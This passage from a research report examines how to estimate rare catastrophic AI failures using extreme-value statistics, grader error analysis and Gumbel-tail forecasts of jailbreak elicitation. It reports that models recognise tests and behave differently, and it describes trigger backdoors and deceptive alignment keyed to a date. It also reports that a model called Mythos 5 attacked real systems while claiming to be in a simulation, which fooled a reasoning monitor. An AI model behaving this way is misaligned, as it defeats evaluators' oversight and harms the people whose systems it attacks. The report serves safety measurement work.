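Separate prompts have no natural order, so a tester would group them by template or topic and keep the worst output from each group. The fit then describes the worst output per group. To estimate the probability per output, a tester can instead keep all the exceedances and widen the interval by repeatedly resampling whole groups and refitting.

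Some test suites contain very few families. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes a test suite of "many similar variants of three core scenarios". If the variants added nothing new, a test with no failures would amount to three independent samples, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 63%. Failures also cluster. The four incidents at Anthropic comprised seven runs, four of those runs were attacks on the same target, and one outside partner had built all the exercises.

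### The same inputs in testing and in use

A curve fitted to test scores describes the tail for test prompts. In use, people may make different requests or word the same requests differently, and the rewordings of the xenophobia request show how much wording alone can matter. People who deliberately search for failures shift the distribution further. A language model can also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

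Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show that models can often tell tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which leading models were surprisingly good at this on 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reports that tests and real use are easier to tell apart from the activations of larger models. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, models kept treating the situation as a test even when told it was real use.

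The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a poor guide to whether it recognizes a test, although testers usually look there for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test situations and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

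Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then compared the symbol with the results of three kinds of method for reading recognition from the model's activations, and none was reliable. A tester therefore can't simply discard the prompts that the model recognised as tests.

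How much this biases an estimate depends on what recognition does to behaviour. Suppose a model fails at rate p in use, recognises a share r of the test prompts, and never fails on those. The test then measures

(1 − r) × p.

At r = 45.5%, the test understates the failure rate by a factor of 1.8, far less than the factor of 60,000 that came from uncertainty about ξ. At r = 99%, the factor is 100. r is probably highest for dramatic scenarios, which are also meant to produce the highest scores. Anthropic withheld the full results of the three-scenario suite because Claude Haiku 4.5 had clearly remarked in all three scenarios that it was being tested.

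Models that recognise a test sometimes behave better and sometimes worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognition improves Claude's behaviour. When Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress remarks about testing, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* sorted runs of Gemini by how the model interpreted the situation in its reasoning. Gemini acted unethically less often when it suspected a safety test or a trap, and more often when it suspected a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted them as tests of its abilities than when it interpreted them as tests of its limits. The Gemini and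 Qwen results are correlations, and an experiment by Knecht and colleagues, which Donnelly and colleagues also cite, found at most small effects from inserting or deleting remarks about being tested in open-weight models. A test result can therefore be too high or too low, and Google DeepMind warns that it often doesn't give even a one-sided bound.

Anthropic's incidents show the opposite mistake. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, and Mythos 5 kept asserting that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as an actual simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real use.

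The most direct fix is to make tests harder for models to distinguish from real use. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated work sessions that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real ones. Developers can also replay real conversations with a new model, which *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research round-up, lists among the methods that measure misbehaviour more accurately. Another approach is to alter the model's activations during the test. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, managed this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, so they knew what the right behaviour was, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

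### A single source for the tail

Imagine two models. Model A never produces the catastrophe. Model B is the same, except that one prompt in ten million contains a trigger, some combination of details that makes it produce the catastrophe every time. A tester gives each model the same 100,000 random prompts. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 99%.

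Over a billion uses, model A produces no catastrophes and model B produces about a hundred. If their sampled outputs are identical, every method that uses only those outputs must return the same estimate for both models. This applies to naive sampling, peaks-over-threshold and any future method.

The argument limits how low a valid upper bound can be. If a method's 95% bound holds for every possible model, it must cover model B's true rate of one in ten million at least 95% of the time. Since the tester nearly always sees the same outputs from both models, the method must also give harmless model A a bound of one in ten million or more about 95% of the time.

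A method that gives one fixed upper bound whenever it sees no catastrophe, and has to be right for every model, can't do better than the rule of three. The worked extrapolation went below that limit when it put the top of its range at 23 in a million from 10,000 outputs. A trigger slightly more common than that would be absent from 10,000 samples 79% of the time, so the range can't be valid for models that might have triggers. Extrapolation improves on the rule of three only by assuming that the tail has no separate part.

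Real failures may well come from several distinct sources. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, cite studies in which harmful prompts fell into distinct groups. They also show that the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can underestimate risk when a rare, high-risk group of prompts is missing from the test set but present in use. In real chatbot conversations, they found that the shape of the tail varied with the score and the sample size. New sources of failure could explain the variation with sample size, but so could a single tail that slowly approaches its final shape.

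The counterexample applies only to someone who has those 100,000 outputs and no other information. It doesn't show that triggers are common or impossible to find. Prior knowledge can help, such as how the developer trained the model and whether an outsider could have tampered with the data. Any estimate of the probability of a trigger has to depend almost entirely on that knowledge, because a clean test changes it so little. If one in a hundred models trained in a certain way has such a trigger, a clean test lowers the probability that this model has one from 1% to 0.99%.

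Related models are another source of information. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a variant of a small model that has had less safety training, and misbehaves often, to estimate how often the small model itself misbehaves. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, compares a model's logits before and after a round of training and exaggerates the difference, so that a once-in-a-million behaviour appears in far fewer samples. Both techniques seem best suited to behaviour that is rare because the model seldom gives that answer to a prompt. If the behaviour is rare because few prompts trigger it, someone may still have to supply one that does.

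Access to the model's internals could remove that need. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, a form of deceptive alignment. Testers would have to forge documents from 2032 well enough to convince it. A trigger could be even harder to find if it depended on a hash function, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. But the part of the network that checks for the trigger is present on every run, and Hilton hopes that someone examining the network could find that part without producing an input that sets it off.

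### A grader that errs less often than the event occurs

Graders make two kinds of mistake. The sensitivity is the fraction of harmful outputs that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless outputs that it flags wrongly. If p is the true probability of a harmful output, flagged outputs come from the harmful share p and the harmless share 1 − p, so

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

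If p is one in a million, the false-positive rate is one in 10,000, and the grader misses nothing, a million outputs will produce on average one real failure and about 100 false alarms. About 99% of the flagged outputs are then harmless, and the observed rate is about 100 times too high. Even a false-positive rate of one in 50,000, roughly the upper limit inferred earlier for the grader that Angell and colleagues used, would give 20 false alarms for each real failure.

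A tester who knew both error rates could solve the equation for p:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This means subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so the tester has to know the false-positive rate very precisely. To measure a rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of one in a million, which is as large as p, the tester would need to grade about 100 million outputs already known to be harmless.

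Peaks-over-threshold has the same weakness in a less obvious form, because grading errors are concentrated among the highest scores. If true severity has an exponential tail and the grader's errors have a heavy one, almost every score above a high enough threshold is there because of a grading error, and the fitted ξ describes the tail of those errors rather than the tail of true severity.

Human review of the flagged outputs removes most of the false alarms. In the example, reviewers would read about 101 outputs in every million. They need to be accurate, because if they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, one false alarm remains for every real failure. For peaks-over-threshold, reviewers can rescore the few hundred exceedances before anyone fits the curve.

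Reviewers can't tell from the flagged outputs which failures the grader missed, or how many. If its sensitivity is 50%, they will confirm only half of the failures. Reading unflagged outputs at random is impractical, because 10,000 of them would contain 0.005 missed failures on average. Reviewers would do better to read those that scored just below the threshold. Testers can also plant known failures and count how many the grader catches, but planted failures resemble those that somebody has already thought of.

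Anthropic's search for further incidents used two stages of this kind. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An earlier search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts from exercises that turned out to have internet access.

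If graders miss the worst outputs more often than the mild ones, the observed tail of severity scores falls faster than the real one, and the extrapolated probability is too low. In one Anthropic test, new monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the fact would have caught two of the three incidents the company had studied in depth. They would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation.

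## Has the generalized Pareto fit been tested on language-model outputs?

Researchers have fitted the GPD to language-model outputs, but no published study appears to have tested whether a curve fitted to a small sample correctly predicts how often worse outputs occur in a much larger one. In the most detailed study so far, Zhou instead tested whether the shape parameter ξ reveals differences between real models that averages can miss. Two models can have the same average toxicity, and the same average over their worst tenth of outputs, but differ in how fast the tail falls beyond that. The shape parameter did not reveal such differences. The study is most useful for its three examples of false alarms, in which a less careful analysis of the same data would have reported a heavy tail or a difference in shape that the evidence did not support.

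### Five checks fixed in advance

Zhou gave 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings from the web, to each of four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt at temperature 1. Detoxify, a program that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, then scored each continuation without its prompt.

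Before the full run, Zhou set five conditions that a pair of models had to meet:

1. Their average scores are practically equal.
2. The averages of their worst tenth of scores are practically equal.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. The Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far the data depart from a fitted curve and gives extra weight to the extremes, does not reject the GPD for either model.
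5. Each model's ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points either way, for example from the top 3% of scores to the top 5% or the top 1%.

The first two conditions require the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie within a preset tolerance. A non-significant test result is not enough, because tests on small samples seldom detect a difference. A pair that meets all five conditions counts as different in shape only if the 95% intervals for ξ do not overlap and the two estimates differ by more than 0.10.

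### A difference that vanished with more data

The first false alarm came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou compared Qwen with copies that received random noise in their input. With the threshold at the top 5%, each version had 100 exceedances. The estimate of ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. Every version in the pilot had comfortably passed the goodness-of-fit test, because 100 points are compatible with many different GPDs.

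The standard errors also show that the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. At these values of ξ, the formula (1 + ξ)/√k gives standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.20 for the estimates, and so 0.26 for their difference, which is nearly as large as the difference itself. The 95% intervals in the pilot also overlapped widely, so only someone who compared the estimates without looking at the intervals would have believed the false alarm.

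The same formula shows how much data a comparison needs. If two models have k exceedances each and similar shapes, the standard error of the difference is (1 + ξ)√(2/k). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, Δ must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80%). This gives

k ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

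The table shows Zhou's results for ξ near zero, with a last column that applies the same arithmetic to a higher threshold.

| True difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Outputs per model, threshold at top 5% | Outputs per model, threshold at top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 39,300 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 157,000 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 | 320,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 628,000 |

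Heavy tails need more. At ξ = 0.9, every number in the table except the first column rises by a factor of 3.6.

These are minimums for an ordinary significance test, and Zhou's rule is stricter. Zhou measured how much stricter by drawing pairs of samples from GPDs with known shapes. When the shapes were equal, the rule gave a false positive at most 4% of the time. It detected a true difference of 0.15 in 79% of trials with 1,000 exceedances and 90% with 1,500. It detected a true difference of exactly 0.10 about 46% of the time, because about half of the estimated differences fall below the required 0.10.

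### A heavy tail produced by the scale

The four models had ξ between 0.91 and 1.21 on Detoxify's own scale from 0 to 1, with the threshold at the top 5%. Those would be extremely heavy tails, and the average exceedance would be infinite where ξ is above 1. Detoxify scores can't exceed 1, so these values can't describe the far tail. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the GPD for three of the four models. When Zhou raised the threshold to the top 1%, Mistral-Nemo's ξ went from 1.21 to −1.01, which describes scores spread evenly up to a hard limit.

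Zhou attributes both the negative ξ and the values near 1 to the score's upper limit. The limit explains the negative ξ, since about 14% of Mistral-Nemo's exceedances at the higher threshold were above 0.9, and Zhou shows that scores piling up just below a limit push the fitted ξ towards −1. But a limit should lower ξ, so it doesn't explain the values near 1.

A more likely cause is that most scores were close to 0. In the pilot, Qwen's scores averaged about 0.003, and even its worst tenth averaged 0.02. A score that small is approximately the exponential of its logit, and, as in the earlier example of e^S, taking exponentials turns an exponential tail into a heavy one (here with ξ equal to the scale σ of the logits' tail). Scores of this kind look heavy-tailed when they are far from 1 and bounded when they are close to it, regardless of the model's behavior.

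Zhou then refitted the tails after a logit transform.

| Model | ξ on the 0-to-1 scale, top 5% | ξ on the logit scale, top 1% | 95% interval on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 | −0.23 to 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.09 |

All four models now passed the goodness-of-fit test, and the heavy tails were gone. But this comparison changes the threshold as well as the scale. The top 1% contains a fifth as many points as the top 5%, and the test rejects less often when it has fewer points. The logit transform is still the right choice for a score like Detoxify's, but the evidence that a GPD then fits all four models comes from about 300 points per model.

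### A second grader

Zhou also tried an unbounded score, the average negative log-probability per token of the same continuations under Qwen2.5-3B. For this score, the goodness-of-fit test rejected the GPD for every model at the top 5%, 3% and 1%.

The continuations with very high scores suggest why. They included a stray end marker, a fragment of JavaScript in the middle of a sentence and some stilted instructions about fonts. These are different kinds of text rather than more extreme versions of ordinary prose, and Zhou infers that the tail is a mixture. If so, the condition that the tail has a single source fails here, and transforming the score can't fix that. Zhou suggests using either a grader aimed at one kind of content or a model of the tail that allows for several kinds.

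### One threshold out of five

Zhou also compared all six pairs of models using Detoxify scores on the logit scale, at five thresholds from the top 5% to the top 1%. At the top 3%, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met the first four conditions, their shape parameters differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. No pair achieved this at the other four thresholds, but someone who reported only the top 3% would have had a publishable result.

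Zhou calls this threshold fishing. It can happen without dishonesty, because an analyst has to try several thresholds to check whether the estimates are stable. Reporting the estimates at every threshold tried prevents it.

The pair failed the stability condition. According to Zhou, Qwen's ξ moved by more than 0.05 at both neighbouring thresholds, but the study's figures support this at only one of them. Qwen's ξ was 0.008 at the top 3% and −0.004 at the top 1%, a change of 0.012, so the rejection must depend on the top 5%. The two models also still differed by 0.095 at the top 1%. The result at the top 3% is unconfirmed, but it has not been shown to be false.

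The condition is also very strict for this amount of data. The top 3% of 30,000 outputs gives 900 exceedances and the top 1% gives 300. Even if a tail follows a GPD exactly, sampling error makes the two estimates of ξ differ by more than 0.05 in more than a quarter of samples, so a pair of such tails would fail about half the time. A tolerance based on the standard error would avoid this problem.

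### The final comparison

Zhou based the final verdict on the top 1% and acknowledges choosing it after seeing the results. No pair counted as differing in shape. But only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had comparable averages, so the verdict depends on that one pair. Their shapes differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Halving the tolerances for the averages leaves no comparable pairs. Doubling them gives three, none of which differs in shape by more than 0.10.

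The bigger problem is that each model has only about 300 exceedances, which is below Zhou's own minimum of 500 and less than a fifth of the 1,570 needed to detect a difference of 0.10. Under the third condition, no pair of models was comparable at this threshold. The stability condition also can't be applied in full, because moving the threshold up by two percentage points from the top 1% leaves no data.

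With 300 exceedances, a difference must be about 0.23 or larger for an ordinary test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Zhou cautions that the stricter rule detects a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, but that figure assumes about 1,500 exceedances. With 300, the same calculation gives about 6%. The study therefore provides very little evidence on whether these four models have tails of different shapes. Its warnings about small samples, bounded scores and the choice of threshold still hold.

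### Studies that come close to testing a forecast

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a tester needs an accurate forecast for one model, whether or not ξ differs between models. Zhou did not compare any forecast with the results of a larger sample.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of error severity in open-weight models, gives the expected number of errors per million queries at several levels of severity. It calculates these numbers by scaling up counts from several thousand graded answers, without using the fitted curves. The paper describes its fitted tail parameter as a summary of shape and "not a calibrated extrapolator". Counting was enough because even the best models made about 3,000 errors per million queries, or one in 330, at the level the paper calls catastrophic.

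The nearest thing to a real test is a side experiment in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), who train models so that forecasts of their worst failures become more accurate. They fitted a GPD to the ten largest exceedances among 44 prompts and compared its forecast with the highest score among 891 others. Each score was the probability that the model's answer would begin with a particular forbidden word, so the scores measured the risk of a prompt, not the severity of an output. Schwarzer and Niekum report only how much their training reduced the forecast's error, so the size of the error for an ordinary model is unknown. It could easily have been large, since ten exceedances give ξ a standard error of about 0.3.

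In another experiment, they did extrapolate scores of model outputs, using real ChatGPT conversations. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest of 5,000 scores, which amounts to assuming ξ = 0. They then compared the line's forecast with the highest of 50,000 scores and measured the error in units of the tail's local slope. On an exactly exponential tail, the score exceeded once in 50,000 is 2.3 of these units above the score exceeded once in 5,000.

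For Detoxify scores, the forecast was too high by 2.46 units on average, more than the entire rise it was supposed to predict. About 0.8 of that comes from the way Schwarzer and Niekum fit the line, which would produce the same bias on a perfect exponential tail. They suspect that the score's upper limit caused the rest, but their follow-up checks were inconclusive. When they scored answers by average surprise per token instead, the error was 0.83 units, almost exactly what the fitting method alone would produce. Zhou's test rejected the GPD for this same kind of score. Evidently, a poor fit over the top 1% doesn't rule out a reasonable average forecast from the top ten scores, at least when extrapolating by a factor of ten.

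### Peaks-over-threshold as a training tool

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers use peaks-over-threshold to train systems that avoid rare large losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained neural networks to hedge an option, which means trading to offset what the option's seller may have to pay. They trained every network to minimise the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases, estimating that average from the raw sample for some networks and from a fitted GPD for others.

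The two methods performed almost identically on 100,000 ordinary simulated price histories. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested them on 3,000 histories from the most extreme 0.1%, ranked by the option's payout. The average loss on these was 10.03 with the GPD and 17.49 without it. They caution that this difference doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. They measured the losses of the trained networks, not the accuracy of the tail estimates used in training.

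*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao et al., 2025) used a GPD to keep simulated robots within a limit on accumulated penalties. The robots broke the limit less often than robots trained by earlier methods, and in one task the method worked with as few as ten samples for the fit. The GPD also matched the observed penalties better than a normal distribution did, but this comparison used the same data as the fit. Ten samples can't determine ξ precisely, so the result suggests that even a rough estimate of the tail can improve training, but forecasting how often a catastrophe will occur requires a much more accurate estimate.

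### The missing experiment

A direct test would need one model that is cheap to run, a fixed input distribution and a continuous severity score, on the logit scale if the score is bounded. Researchers would generate and score perhaps 10 million outputs and treat the observed frequencies as the truth. They would then take 100 separate samples of 10,000, fit a GPD to each by a rule fixed in advance, and use each fit to predict how often outputs exceed the levels that the full set exceeds once in 10,000, once in 100,000 and once in a million outputs. Only ten outputs would exceed the highest level, which gives its true frequency to within about 30%, but that is precise enough to detect a prediction that is wrong by a factor of ten.

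*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses part of this design. It fits a GPD to each of 100 independent data sets of 400 observations and shows how much the fitted curves vary.

The most important result of a test on language models would be how often the 95% intervals contain the true frequency. Researchers should also report whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low, how much they vary from sample to sample, and whether assuming ξ = 0 works better than estimating it. They would have to repeat the test with several scores, because existing results differ so much from one score to another.

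Researchers can already sample enough outputs to test the fit. Angell and colleagues have drawn about 3 million answers from each of five small models, although their five-grade scale is too coarse for a generalized Pareto distribution. The 30,000 outputs per model that Zhou collected would be enough for a small test. A researcher could fit the distribution to 2,000 outputs at a time and predict how often outputs exceed a score that only ten of the 30,000 exceed. Jones and colleagues have done a similar check for the related problem of finding the riskiest prompts, forecasting from at most 1,000 prompts and comparing the forecasts with sets of up to 90,000.

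## Can the riskiest test prompts predict the riskiest prompts in use?

Peaks-over-threshold extrapolates from how bad the outputs were, whereas Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, extrapolate from how likely each prompt is to produce one particular bad output. Even a prompt that the model has refused every time has some probability of producing that output, called its elicitation probability, which might be one in a billion or one in fifty. The method can therefore use the highest elicitation probabilities among a thousand test prompts to forecast the highest among 100,000, even if none of the test prompts has produced the bad output.

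### From elicitation probabilities to a straight line

The method converts each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and covers the whole number line. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, one half becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.60. With m test prompts, the procedure is:

1. Compute p for every test prompt and convert it to ψ.
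2. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the fraction of all prompts that score above it as i/(m + 1). (Schwarzer and Niekum inferred this detail from a published graph.)
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, by least squares, where S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

Let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, and putting this into the line gives

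log(1/n) = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints log n − b instead of log n + b, which is a slip in the sign. To turn Q back into a probability, the tester computes p = exp(−exp(−Q)), which gives

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log p falls as a power of n, so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts. The tenth-riskiest, which marks the top 1 in 100, has an elicitation probability of one in a million. The riskiest, which marks the top 1 in 1,000, has a probability of one in 10,000. For simplicity, the line here is drawn through only these two points, not the eight between them. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so on this line each tenfold increase in prompts divides −log p by 1.5.

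| Number of prompts | −log p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% (forecast) |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% (forecast) |

A tester who took one answer from each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. The forecast, however, is that a set of 100,000 prompts will include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

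The same line reaches p = 50% at about one prompt in 2.4 billion, which is the forecast behaviour frequency for that threshold. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw simulated prompts, using the measured probabilities for common prompts and the line for rarer ones. In this example, the chance of at least one harmful output from 100,000 prompts is about 12%, seven times the risk from the worst prompt alone. About nine-tenths of that 12% comes from prompts beyond the 1-in-1,000 level, where the tester has no data.

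### Peaks-over-threshold with the shape fixed

Take any threshold u on the straight part of the line. Among prompts that score above u, the fraction that exceed it by more than y is

S(u + y)/S(u) = exp(ay) = exp(−y/σ), with σ = −1/a.

This is the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0. Jones and colleagues' Gumbel-tail method therefore applies peaks-over-threshold to ψ, with the shape parameter ξ fixed in advance and the scale parameter σ fitted by least squares.

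Fixing ξ at zero means assuming that every model has prompts that produce the bad output almost every time, and that only their rarity is unknown. This is because an exponential tail has no upper limit, and ψ can grow without limit only if p approaches 1. But a model's safety training might keep the probability below 1% for every prompt, in which case its tail on the ψ scale would have a negative ξ. The next table shows three tails through the same two measured points as before.

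| Shape ξ | Top 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in a billion | Highest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.23% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 0 | 1.7% | 45% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 17% | Over 99.99% | 100% |

Ten exceedances give ξ a standard error of about 0.3, so the test data can't tell these rows apart.

The choice of scale affects the forecast as much as the shape does. A straight line on the logit scale would also keep every forecast between 0 and 1 and amount to assuming ξ = 0, but through the same two points it forecasts 50% for the top 1 in 100,000 instead of 1.7%.

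Jones and colleagues justify the ψ scale by analogy with training. When a language model trains for longer, the logarithm of its average loss (its average −log p on real text) falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. Searching through n prompts for the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the riskiest prompt found might fall in the same way as n grows. This is a reason to try the scale, but it doesn't prove that the line must be straight. Pernice and Aranguri point out that the pattern may depend more on how much the prompts in a data set vary than on how the model's outputs are distributed. If so, we can't rely on a line fitted to one collection of prompts to make predictions about another, even for the same model.

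### The test on dangerous substances

The main experiment covers 19 questions, ten about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. For each question, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. They discarded prompts that already contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They then measured p for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

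In most tests, p is the probability of one fixed sentence containing the key fact, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. The tests of behaviour frequency instead use the probability of the key word alone, given the part of the sentence before it. This probability is much higher, but it describes the case where an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to the ψ scores of all the test prompts, which is the same as assuming that −log p is log-normal. This log-normal method extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the riskiest ones.

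The table gives the average size of the error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. It also includes two experiments described below.

| Experiment | Quantity | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances | Worst-query risk | 1.7 (factor of 50) | 2.4 (factor of 250) |
| Dangerous substances | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (factor of 6) | 3.7 (factor of 5,000) |
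| Dangerous substances | Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 (factor of 20) | 2.5 (factor of 300) |
| Sampled answers | Worst-query risk | 0.17 (factor of 1.5) | Could not be fitted |
| Misaligned choices | Worst-query risk | 0.06 (factor of 1.1) | 0.12 (factor of 1.3) |
| Misaligned choices | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 (factor of 11) | 4.1 (factor of 12,500) |

Forecasts of worst-query risk missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, which is poor for a single forecast. The errors were also uneven. Since 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500. A tester cannot tell which group a particular forecast belongs to.

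The average error falls from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method hardly improves. With only 100 test prompts, the two methods are about equally accurate at forecasting the riskiest of 10,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues give a more favourable figure in Anthropic's summary of the work, where 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

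The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. But their forecast is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, and the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds that level is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%. Even an exact forecast of that level would therefore fall below the highest probability about 63% of the time. Compared with 63% instead of 50%, the Gumbel-tail forecasts are more biased upward than they appear, and the log-normal forecasts are less biased downward.

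The methods differ most in their forecasts of behaviour frequency. To make these forecasts, the tester reads the line in the other direction, starting from a value of p, such as 50%, and finding how rare such prompts are. High in the tail, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the frequency, and the normal distribution's tail is so thin that it predicts high-risk prompts to be thousands of times rarer than they are. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only for behaviour too rare to expect in the test set, which is the case that matters in practice.

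The aggregate-risk forecasts nominally extend to 500,000 prompts, but the researchers drew these repeatedly from the same 100,000. They acknowledge that this slightly understates the true risk. It also means that no test covered prompts rarer than about one in 100,000.

### One sentence as a stand-in for a harmful answer

Scaling up the forecast for the fixed sentence doesn't give a valid forecast for all wordings of the same fact. Suppose, in the worked example, that harmful answers in any wording are together 1,000 times as likely as the one sentence. The two measured probabilities become one in 1,000 and one in ten. −log p then falls by a factor of 3 for each tenfold increase in prompts, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 77%. Multiplying the original forecast of 1.7% by 1,000 would give an impossible 1,700%.

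The no-ceiling assumption is also doubtful when the target output is a fixed sentence. Even a model that complies will usually word its answer differently, and the prompts can't spell out the sentence because they can't contain its key word.

Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 answers each where the behaviour was rarer, and counted the share that contained the key word anywhere. Using up to 1,000 of these prompts, they forecast the highest share among up to 10,000 others. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, against 0.47 for assuming that the worst prompt in use would be no worse than the worst in the test. In absolute terms, they report an error of 0.17 in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix.

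In some cases, no test prompt worked more than half the time, but a later prompt did. The forecast predicted such a prompt in 75% of these cases. Jones and colleagues don't report how often it predicted one when none appeared.

This check is closer to the question a developer would ask, but it covers much more common behaviour. With 100 answers per prompt, any measured share above zero is between 1% and 100%, so a forecast in that range can be off by at most two orders of magnitude. The accuracy of 0.17 doesn't carry over to behaviour that occurs once in a million answers.

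Sampling also adds an error that the check can't detect. If 1,000 prompts all had an elicitation probability of exactly 1% and each was answered 100 times, the highest count of harmful answers for any prompt would usually be 5 or 6. The ten highest shares would form a rising line even though the prompts were equally risky. The check misses this error because the "true" maximum among the later prompts came from the same kind of count, so chance inflated it too.

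Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer with less compute. They present it as a complement to the Gumbel-tail method because it doesn't need a fixed sentence. Their forecast for reworded requests covered little more than twice as many prompts as it was based on, so its success is not evidence about long extrapolations.

### Misaligned choices

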